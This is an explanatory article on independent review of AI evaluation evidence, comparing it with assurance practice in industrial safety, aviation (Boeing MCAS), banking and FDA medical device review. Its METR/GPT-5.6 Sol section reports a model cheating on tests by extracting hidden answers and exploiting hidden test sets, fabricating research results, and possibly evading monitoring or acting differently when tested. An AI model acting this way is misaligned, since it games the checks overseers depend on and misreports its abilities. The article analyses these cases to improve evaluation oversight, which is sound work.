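# Independent review of AI evaluation evidence in high-stakes decisions

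## What independent review of evaluation evidence is

Independent review of AI evaluation evidence is the examination of test results, and of the arguments based on them, by people who did not produce them and do not gain from the outcome. Developers of AI systems usually run their own tests, and the results help determine whether a system is sold, certified or publicly described as safe. Evaluation evidence includes scores, the design of the tests, the raw results, logs of what the system did, the analyses, and the reasoning that leads from these to a claim about the system's abilities or safety. A review is first-party when the developer's own staff carry it out, second-party when a customer does, and third-party when a body that is neither developer nor customer does.

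A developer uses evaluation evidence to decide whether to deploy a model and whether the model has reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Certifiers use the evidence to decide whether a product meets legal requirements, companies use it to decide what to tell the public about safety, and government offices use it to decide what to buy.

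Evaluation, verification and audit are different activities, though people often use the words loosely. Evaluation produces evidence by giving a model tasks and recording what happens. Verification checks a particular claim against evidence. An audit assesses a developer's practice against a standard. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats checking claims as one form of audit and adds questions about data, documentation and monitoring. Where no consensus standard exists, NTIA expects auditors to weigh many factors, so it calls disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical. A developer could pass an audit by following its testing procedure exactly, even if the procedure tested for the wrong thing.

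### From test to decision

One claim that can be followed from beginning to end is that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out AI research and development (R&D) by itself. OpenAI released the model to selected partners in June 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examined it before the release and published the result (METR, 2026).

An evaluator first chooses which threat to test for. METR was concerned about a catastrophic loss of human control, which a model able to automate AI research might bring closer. It measured what the model could do and largely left aside alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend), because it thought capability limited this risk more than alignment did in current models. METR expects that judgement to hold less well as models improve. A developer can test thoroughly for one danger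 and leave out a worse one, so a reviewer needs a list of the threats the developer considered, including those it dropped and why.

The reviewer next examines the design of the test. METR used its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR has skilled professionals attempt the work and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with no background knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. The tasks can be scored by a computer and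 are tidier than most real work, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier ones. To judge how well the suite represents AI research, a reviewer has to see the tasks and the human times, and know who the humans were.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. With too little of it, a dangerous model can look safe. METR first tries prompts and software tools on a small development set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set and checks whether it had enough computing budget to finish. A model might also hold back deliberately. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of the written reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, helped show that this was unlikely. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about the evaluation environment, so the same check is more pressing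 there. A reviewer needs access to the model's reasoning for that check, and also needs the prompts, tools and computing budgets.

Scoring is where the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol broke down. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another case it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. The estimate then depended on what to do with those runs:

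| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

None of the three scoring rules is plainly right. Counting a cheat as a failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, which makes sense when judging how useful it is. But when judging whether a model is too weak to be dangerous, this can understate its ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting a cheat as a success can overstate its ability, since finding a hidden answer does not prove that the model could work it out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that discarding the runs, which may seem neutral,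 threw away data from some of the most informative tasks.

If METR had published only the figure of 11.3 hours, readers would have placed GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and would not have known that another scoring rule gives a number about 24 times larger. Knowing the scoring rule would not be enough either, because any cheating that METR misses counts as success and inflates the estimate. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. A second reader needs the logs to decide whether a flagged run was a cheat, to look for cheats among the unflagged runs, and to see whether the wording of the task invited the behaviour, which METR believes can happen.

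Numbers that look more solid have the same problem. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI led its announcement with a score of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged instances of cheating on tasks and fabricating research results in its system card, the document describing a model's tests and risks. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell whether cheating contributed to it.

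The statistical analysis explains why the estimates lie so far apart. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones. On a logarithmic scale of task length it can take this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Estimating h requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the suite has few long ones. METR (2026) counted 31 tasks that would take a human eight hours or more among the 228 in the suite when it was enlarged in January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that five would take 16 hours or more. Changing the verdict on a handful of long runs can therefore change h greatly, and a value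 of 270 hours is far longer than the tasks that would have to support it. METR regards any estimate of h above 16 hours as unreliable.

Estimates can be noisy even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of curve also affects the results. The 50% horizon h and the slope β fix every point on the curve, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β) and adds no separate information. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, notes that better performance on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% figure. A reviewer needs the result of every run and the analysis code to find these problems.

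Someone must infer the claim from the number. METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but METR's third-party evaluation relied partly on first-party evidence, so a reviewer would want to examine those scores as closely as METR's own.

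Even a sound measurement may not predict how a model performs in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that by October the company's agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own. Taken literally, a horizon of 11 hours implies success on more than half of tasks that long. The comparison is rough because the tasks and methods differ, but it is a reason not to treat a horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in a laboratory.

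The last step is the decision, where people who agree about a risk may still classify the model differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, yet found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer might also reinterpret a threshold after seeing the results. The reviewer therefore needs a copy of the decision rule dated before the test and a record of who applied it.

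How much scrutiny the decision deserves depends on consequence and uncertainty. Consequence is the harm that follows if people act on the claim and it is false, judged by how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Uncertainty is how much informed people could still disagree about the claim after seeing the evidence. A confidence interval captures only part of this uncertainty. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval under the standard scoring rule ran from 5 to 40 hours, but the choice of scoring rule moved the estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

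### Four kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent of the work, in the sense of not having produced the evidence. METR was independent of OpenAI's tests in this sense, but it could not independently review its own tests. METR publishes the analysis code and raw data for its time-horizon series, which gives outsiders some means of reviewing that work.

Independence from management is harder to secure. A colleague from another department may have taken no part in the tests but still report to the executive who wants the release. NTIA acknowledges that internal evaluators have better access to the relevant material, but warns that organisations may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. An outside reviewer can also be subject to the developer's management. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had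 to approve its post about the work. METR says that the parties understood this as a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A more familiar problem is that evaluators can depend financially on the companies they evaluate. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, evaluators have told the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating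 they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Refusing fees removes only part of the pressure, because an evaluator still needs a company's invitation to test an unreleased model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens (usage credit for their models).

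Independence from the method gets less attention. A second team with no ties to METR or OpenAI could rerun all 228 tasks and confirm the result, but every weakness in the tasks would affect the second result too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several weaknesses that METR had disclosed: automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents, and few tasks in which mistakes are penalized. He also objects to the small and, in his view, biased sample of people who supplied the human times. Models that attempt the same tasks can still be compared on those tasks, so he goes too far in concluding that we learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. But his criticism is a sound argument against relying on repetition alone.

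### How deep a review can go

Review depth is how much a reviewer does, and each further step can expose errors that the previous one missed. A proposal for AI Assurance Levels grades audits of the leading developers on a four-point scale. Reading the report takes the least effort. It can reveal a missing confidence interval or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, but the reviewer depends on what the writers chose to disclose.

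Re-analysing the raw data catches mistakes in the calculation, such as the error METR corrected in March 2026. That error was in regularisation, a setting that restrains the fitted curve, and it had affected METR's published measurements. A reviewer with run-by-run data can also apply a different scoring rule, if the data record which runs involved cheating.

Repeating the tests can expose poor elicitation or broken software that reanalyzing the original data would not reveal. It requires access to the model and takes time. METR estimates that a time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks.

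Reviewers need new tests to find weaknesses that the existing ones miss. In November 2026, METR extended its own methods in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Even a careful repeat of the older tests could not have found that weakness, because every task in them had an answer a computer could check.

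Some questions require access inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, but worried that later models might learn to evade the monitoring. It thought ordinary pre-release testing could not check for this without deep access to internal systems. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR this kind of access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data.

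When a reviewer has such access, outsiders may be unable to check the evidence behind its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Readers have to trust METR about the redacted evidence, so its independence matters more to them than it would if they could check the data themselves.

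## How aviation, industrial control and banking grade independence by hazard

Chemical plants, aircraft makers and banks had to decide who should check their work long before AI developers did. In all three industries, the choice depends on how much harm a failure could cause, so someone has to judge that potential harm before anyone can apply the rules.

### A colleague, a department or an organisation

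IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a reactor rises too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued the standard's second edition in 2010. The standard requires a functional safety assessment, in which an assessor who meets a minimum level of independence judges from the evidence whether the system is safe enough.

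The lowest level is an independent person, who took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and resources.

The standard bases the required level of independence on the harm a failure could cause and the uncertainty about the design. If the worst outcome is a minor injury, an independent person is enough. If a failure could permanently injure someone or kill one person, the assessor must be at least an independent person or, in harder cases, an independent department. If it could kill several people, the minimum is an independent department or, in harder cases, an independent organisation. If it could kill very many people, the assessor must be an independent organisation. Cases are harder when the engineers have little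 experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new.

A second scale has the same steps but uses the safety integrity level (SIL), which expresses how reliable a safety function has to be. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from an industrial automation company, quotes this scale. SIL 1 needs an independent person, SIL 2 a person or a department, SIL 3 a department or an organisation, and SIL 4 an organisation. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, SIL n corresponds to this range:

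10^−(n+1) ≤ PFD < 10^−n

PFD is the average probability that the function fails when it is needed. Suppose that pressure in a reactor would rise dangerously once a year, and that the company will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail once in 5,000 demands, which is a PFD of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and falls in SIL 3. The assessor must come from another department at least. If the engineers instead estimate that dangerous pressure would occur once in ten years, the permitted PFD rises to 2 × 10⁻³. The function drops to SIL 2, and a colleague from the same department may be enough. A tenfold change in one estimate can therefore reduce how independent the assessor must be for the same reactor.

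IEC 61508 partly guards against this. According to the engineering company ABB, the independence requirement also depends on the stage of the work. The SIL scale applies while engineers design and build the safety system, but the consequence scale applies to the hazard analysis, where they make the estimates that later determine the SIL. If the explosion could kill several people, someone from outside the department has to assess those estimates, however rare the engineers think the explosion is.

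Even the highest level of independence does not always require an outside reviewer. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, which draws on the text of the standard, explains that a company may use its own staff as the "independent organisation" if they have separate management and resources. Such a review is still first-party, because the reviewers work for the company that wants to start the plant.

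Process plants can also follow a related standard, IEC 61511, which has looser rules on independence. According to ABB, its independence requirement does not depend on consequences or SIL. Two plants with the same hazard can therefore have assessors with different degrees of independence because their owners adopted different standards. IEC 61511 has stricter rules on timing. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) gives guidance on the standard's first three assessments, which follow the hazard analysis, the design and the installation. The third has to take place before the company introduces the hazard, for example by filling the reactor.

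### Counting the checks on aircraft software

DO-178C is the main guidance for software in civil aircraft. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as one way to meet certification requirements. A company that uses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for its software's level. An objective is something the company must demonstrate, such as that the code matches its requirements.

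The level depends on what could happen to the aircraft if the software failed. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, gives these numbers:

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 |
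| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 26 | 5 |

Software that cannot affect safety is Level E and has no objectives. Other summaries of DO-178C list three fewer objectives with independence at each level (30, 18, 5 and 2 at Levels A to D), which suggests that they classify the same three objectives differently. Both sets of counts rise steeply with the hazard.

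Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but 12 more objectives need a second person. One of the two added objectives requires engineers to show through tests that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a command fires only when P and Q are both true, they need three tests: one with both true, one with only P false and one with only Q false.

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines an objective with independence as a check by someone who did not produce the item. That person can be a close colleague and need not be independent of management. Regulators add another review when they certify the aircraft.

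Engineers set the software level before they apply DO-178C, in a separate safety assessment of the whole system. The assessment rests on their judgement of how a failure would unfold in flight, including how the pilots would respond.

### How Boeing rated MCAS

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. It moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Two aircraft crashed after MCAS activated on false readings, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 about six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019.

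According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing's safety assessment classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". For software considered alone, that rating corresponds to Level C, but MCAS shared a computer with other functions, so its rating did not by itself determine the level of the code. The rating also affected how closely engineers had to study the rest of the system, because a hazardous or catastrophic rating normally requires a numerical analysis of the faults that could lead to the failure, while a major rating often does not. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out dependence on one sensor, because certification practice does not allow a single fault to destroy an aircraft.

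The "major" rating depended on assumptions about pilots. Boeing assumed that a crew would notice the nose moving, pull back on the controls and trim the aircraft to relieve the force. If the movement continued, the crew would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric trim. Boeing checked these assumptions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move but, according to the NTSB, did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. Its test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the crews in the two accidents faced, and those crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

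Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

The FAA was poorly placed to discover the problem itself. Its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) scheme lets a manufacturer's employees do certification work for the agency, so Boeing's own employees checked the company's compliance. In June 2019 the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities from several countries, to review the certification. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

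The panel severely criticized the FAA, even though FAA staff sat on it. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the panel concluded the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly. The panel also cited "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* (2019) reports that the panel found the agency lacked the staff and expertise to oversee MCAS effectively.

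The FAA did not know about some of the changes made to MCAS during development. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis said MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing had raised that limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the panel's similar finding that Boeing's submission lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how strongly it could push the nose down.

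Whoever sets the hazard rating also determines how deeply a system is reviewed. Boeing's engineers rated the failure of MCAS as major, and that rating reduced the scrutiny that might have shown the rating was wrong. Requiring more independent checks of the code would probably not have helped, because MCAS did what its designers had specified. The mistake was in the prediction of what would happen next in the cockpit, and a reviewer who accepted the rating had no reason to re-examine that prediction.

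The US Congress amended the law in 2020 to address this problem. *Analysis of the Organization Designation Authorization in Aircraft Certification* (2022) describes the amendment, which bars the FAA from delegating a finding of compliance, or the review of a required system safety assessment, until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The hazard rating depends on these assumptions. Once the FAA has validated them, a manufacturer's employees can still do much of the detailed work.

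For the redesigned MCAS, the FAA appointed an independent board of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing. Regulators elsewhere made their own assessments. *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, from one of them, describes an investigation that began with MCAS and soon expanded to the whole flight control system and how pilots interact with it. The wider scope mattered because a review limited to MCAS would not have tested the assumption that MCAS was the only problem.

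### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. A mistake can be expensive, so banks have staff who validate the models their colleagues build. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was the main American text on this practice for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

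Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. This required incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's approval has the wrong incentives, and a good statistician whom the trading desk can ignore lacks influence. Validators were generally supposed to be staff who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did additional work.

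Validators examined whether a model's design made sense, monitored the model in use and compared its outputs with what happened. This comparison is easiest to see with a model that predicts a daily loss the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed the prediction two or three times. If they exceed it ten times, the model is very probably wrong, and a validator can show this without disputing its theory.

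The depth of this work depended on materiality, or how much the model mattered to the bank's decisions and finances. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 text with new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which defines materiality more precisely as a combination of exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

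The 2026 guidance kept effective challenge but loosened much of what surrounded it:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | Generally staff with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result | Experts with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Varies with the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Banks covered | All that the agencies supervise, according to size and complexity | Most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets |
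| Status | Banks should make their policies consistent with the guidance | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the scope |

The agencies now judge validation by its rigour and effectiveness rather than by the structure of the bank's risk department. This is reasonable, because a separate department with no technical skill can approve every model it sees, while a capable colleague of the developers might find serious errors. But examiners can check a reporting line more easily than they can judge how critically someone reviews a model. The agencies have also dropped the explicit condition that validators should have no stake in the result. The new text mentions conflicting incentives between developers and validators, but it leaves banks more room to decide when independence is sufficient.

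Banks also risk less by ignoring the guidance. It contains no enforceable standards, according to the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took a firmer approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023 and effective a year later. The statement covers banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It expects these banks to sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity, have them independently validated, and give a named senior manager overall responsibility. The PRA also expects periodic validation of the tiering approach, or another form of critical review by an informed party. This expectation comes closer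 to the lesson of MCAS than the American text does. An American bank may decide that a model is immaterial without any comparable check on that decision, although its internal auditors may evaluate its risk management more generally.

SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, or agentic AI, which can take actions such as making a payment. The American agencies excluded both from their guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but kept simpler kinds of AI within it. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to work out the risks for themselves. The agencies' worry was reasonable, because methods designed for statistical models could give false comfort about a system that writes its own plans. Under IEC 61508, however, new technology is a reason to choose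 the more independent of two assessors.

Examiners could still review banks' use of AI despite the exclusion. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking banks about their AI systems and relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. On 4 November the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners, which uses the federal government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure, and high-consequence uses may warrant measures such as more independent validation.

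A bank would judge those consequences by what the system is allowed to do. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, ranging from Tier 1, where the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances, to Tier 4, which covers uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that a use the bank approved for internal research may need further review before customers encounter it. The framework is voluntary in tone and creates no new requirements, so a bank would not violate it by validating a Tier 1 agent superficially.

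### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

AI evaluation can borrow a basic principle from all three industries, which is that a more dangerous failure calls for a more independent reviewer. The MCAS case is also closely relevant to AI developers that classify the dangers of their own models. A developer that concludes a model is not capable enough to be dangerous may then do less of the testing that might have proved it wrong.

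The methods of review are harder to apply to AI. Aircraft software has a specified function, so a reviewer can check that the code meets each requirement. A general-purpose AI model has no complete list of requirements, and its developer may discover abilities that nobody planned. Measuring code coverage also helps little, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers, and the program that runs it can be short and contain few decisions. Engineers could run every line of that program in tests and still know almost nothing about how the model would respond to a request for help with a cyberattack.

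Industrial engineers also start from known failure modes. They know that valves stick and sensors drift, and often how frequently, so they can calculate a PFD. No comparable record exists for a new AI model that might deceive its developer or exceed its authority. Testing can provide an upper limit, but a weak one. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

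p ≈ 3 / n

as the highest rate consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence. A thousand clean runs, about as many as METR makes in a time-horizon evaluation, would therefore leave open a rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses. To support the one-in-a-billion hourly rate that aviation sets for catastrophic failures, a tester would need about three billion hours without one.

Aviation relies on a disciplined development process and analysis of the whole aircraft, rather than trying to measure software failure at that rate. AI developers cannot yet do the same with much confidence, because nobody has shown that a particular way of training a model makes dangerous behaviour that rare. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Unlike a pressure valve, a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

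The bank's comparison of predictions with outcomes has a similar limit. It works well for daily losses, which provide 250 results a year. It might work for an AI system that screens loan applications, once enough borrowers have repaid or defaulted. It cannot validate a claim that a model will not help someone start an epidemic, because the first outcome to disprove the claim would be the disaster the review was supposed to prevent.

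Stable software is the third condition that AI models fail to meet. An airline flies the version of the software the regulator approved, and the manufacturer has to assess a change before installing it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for AI systems, because their outputs can vary between runs and their behaviour can change when someone updates the model or alters its instructions. The bank may not control those changes. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) warns that a supplier may modify the underlying model without changing its contract with the bank, in which case the validator's report may describe a model the bank no longer uses.

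## Medical AI and the Epic sepsis model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence about many medical devices before they go on sale, and it asks for more when a device is riskier or newer. Its reviewers work for neither the manufacturer nor the hospital. But the manufacturer runs or commissions the tests, and the FDA never reviews some medical software. Hundreds of American hospitals were using one such program, a sepsis predictor from the health-records company Epic Systems, before outside researchers tested it.

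### What the FDA examines before sale

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market:

| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer must show | Who examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Most of Class I (low risk), some of Class II | Compliance with general rules on labelling, registration and manufacturing | Nobody before sale |
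| 510(k) | Most of Class II (moderate risk) | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market | FDA staff; for some devices, an accredited outside body first |
| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | FDA staff, who also set controls for later devices of the same type |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III (high risk) | The same assurance, normally from clinical trials | FDA staff, sometimes with advice from outside experts |

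The FDA makes the final decision on all three reviewed routes, whereas in Europe private notified bodies certify many devices. FDA reviewers mostly read and question the manufacturer's reports and do not normally repeat its tests. A PMA application must include tabulated data from individual patients, which makes re-analysis possible.

A 510(k) application can contain much less evidence. The manufacturer chooses an older device and argues that the new one has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route does not require prospective testing in people. The older device may itself have been cleared this way, so a whole line of products can develop without a clinical trial. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* notes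 that a device with no equivalent must take the De Novo or PMA route, so novelty leads to a stricter review, as it does under IEC 61508. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices that the FDA had let onto the market by 2023, of which 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through PMA.

### Software that escapes review

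Some clinical decision-support software, which advises doctors and nurses about individual patients, is not legally a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces this exclusion to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendation without relying primarily on the software. Software for patients and caregivers is generally still a device, according to CITI Program, a training organisation.

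The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software meeting the other conditions may now give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA calls this enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce device requirements even if they legally apply. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made changes this large without asking for public comment. On 7 January, JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which had recommended more independent review of the evidence for riskier software.

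A sepsis alarm fits the exclusion poorly. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed such an alarm as an example of a device, and Katten, in its *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, still expects oversight of software that issues time-critical directives or obscures its logic. In 2024 the FDA authorised one sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. Epic had released its sepsis model in 2018, four years before the FDA's first final guidance on decision support, and hospitals adopted the model without FDA review.

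### The 2021 validation

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's first model combined data from a patient's health record into a score from 0 to 100 and updated it several times an hour. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

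In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* summarises the main results. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or about 7%.

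The researchers measured discrimination, or how well the scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Suppose someone draws one hospitalisation with sepsis and one without at random, and compares their highest scores, s₁ and s₀. Then

AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic's documents and earlier work with health systems reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

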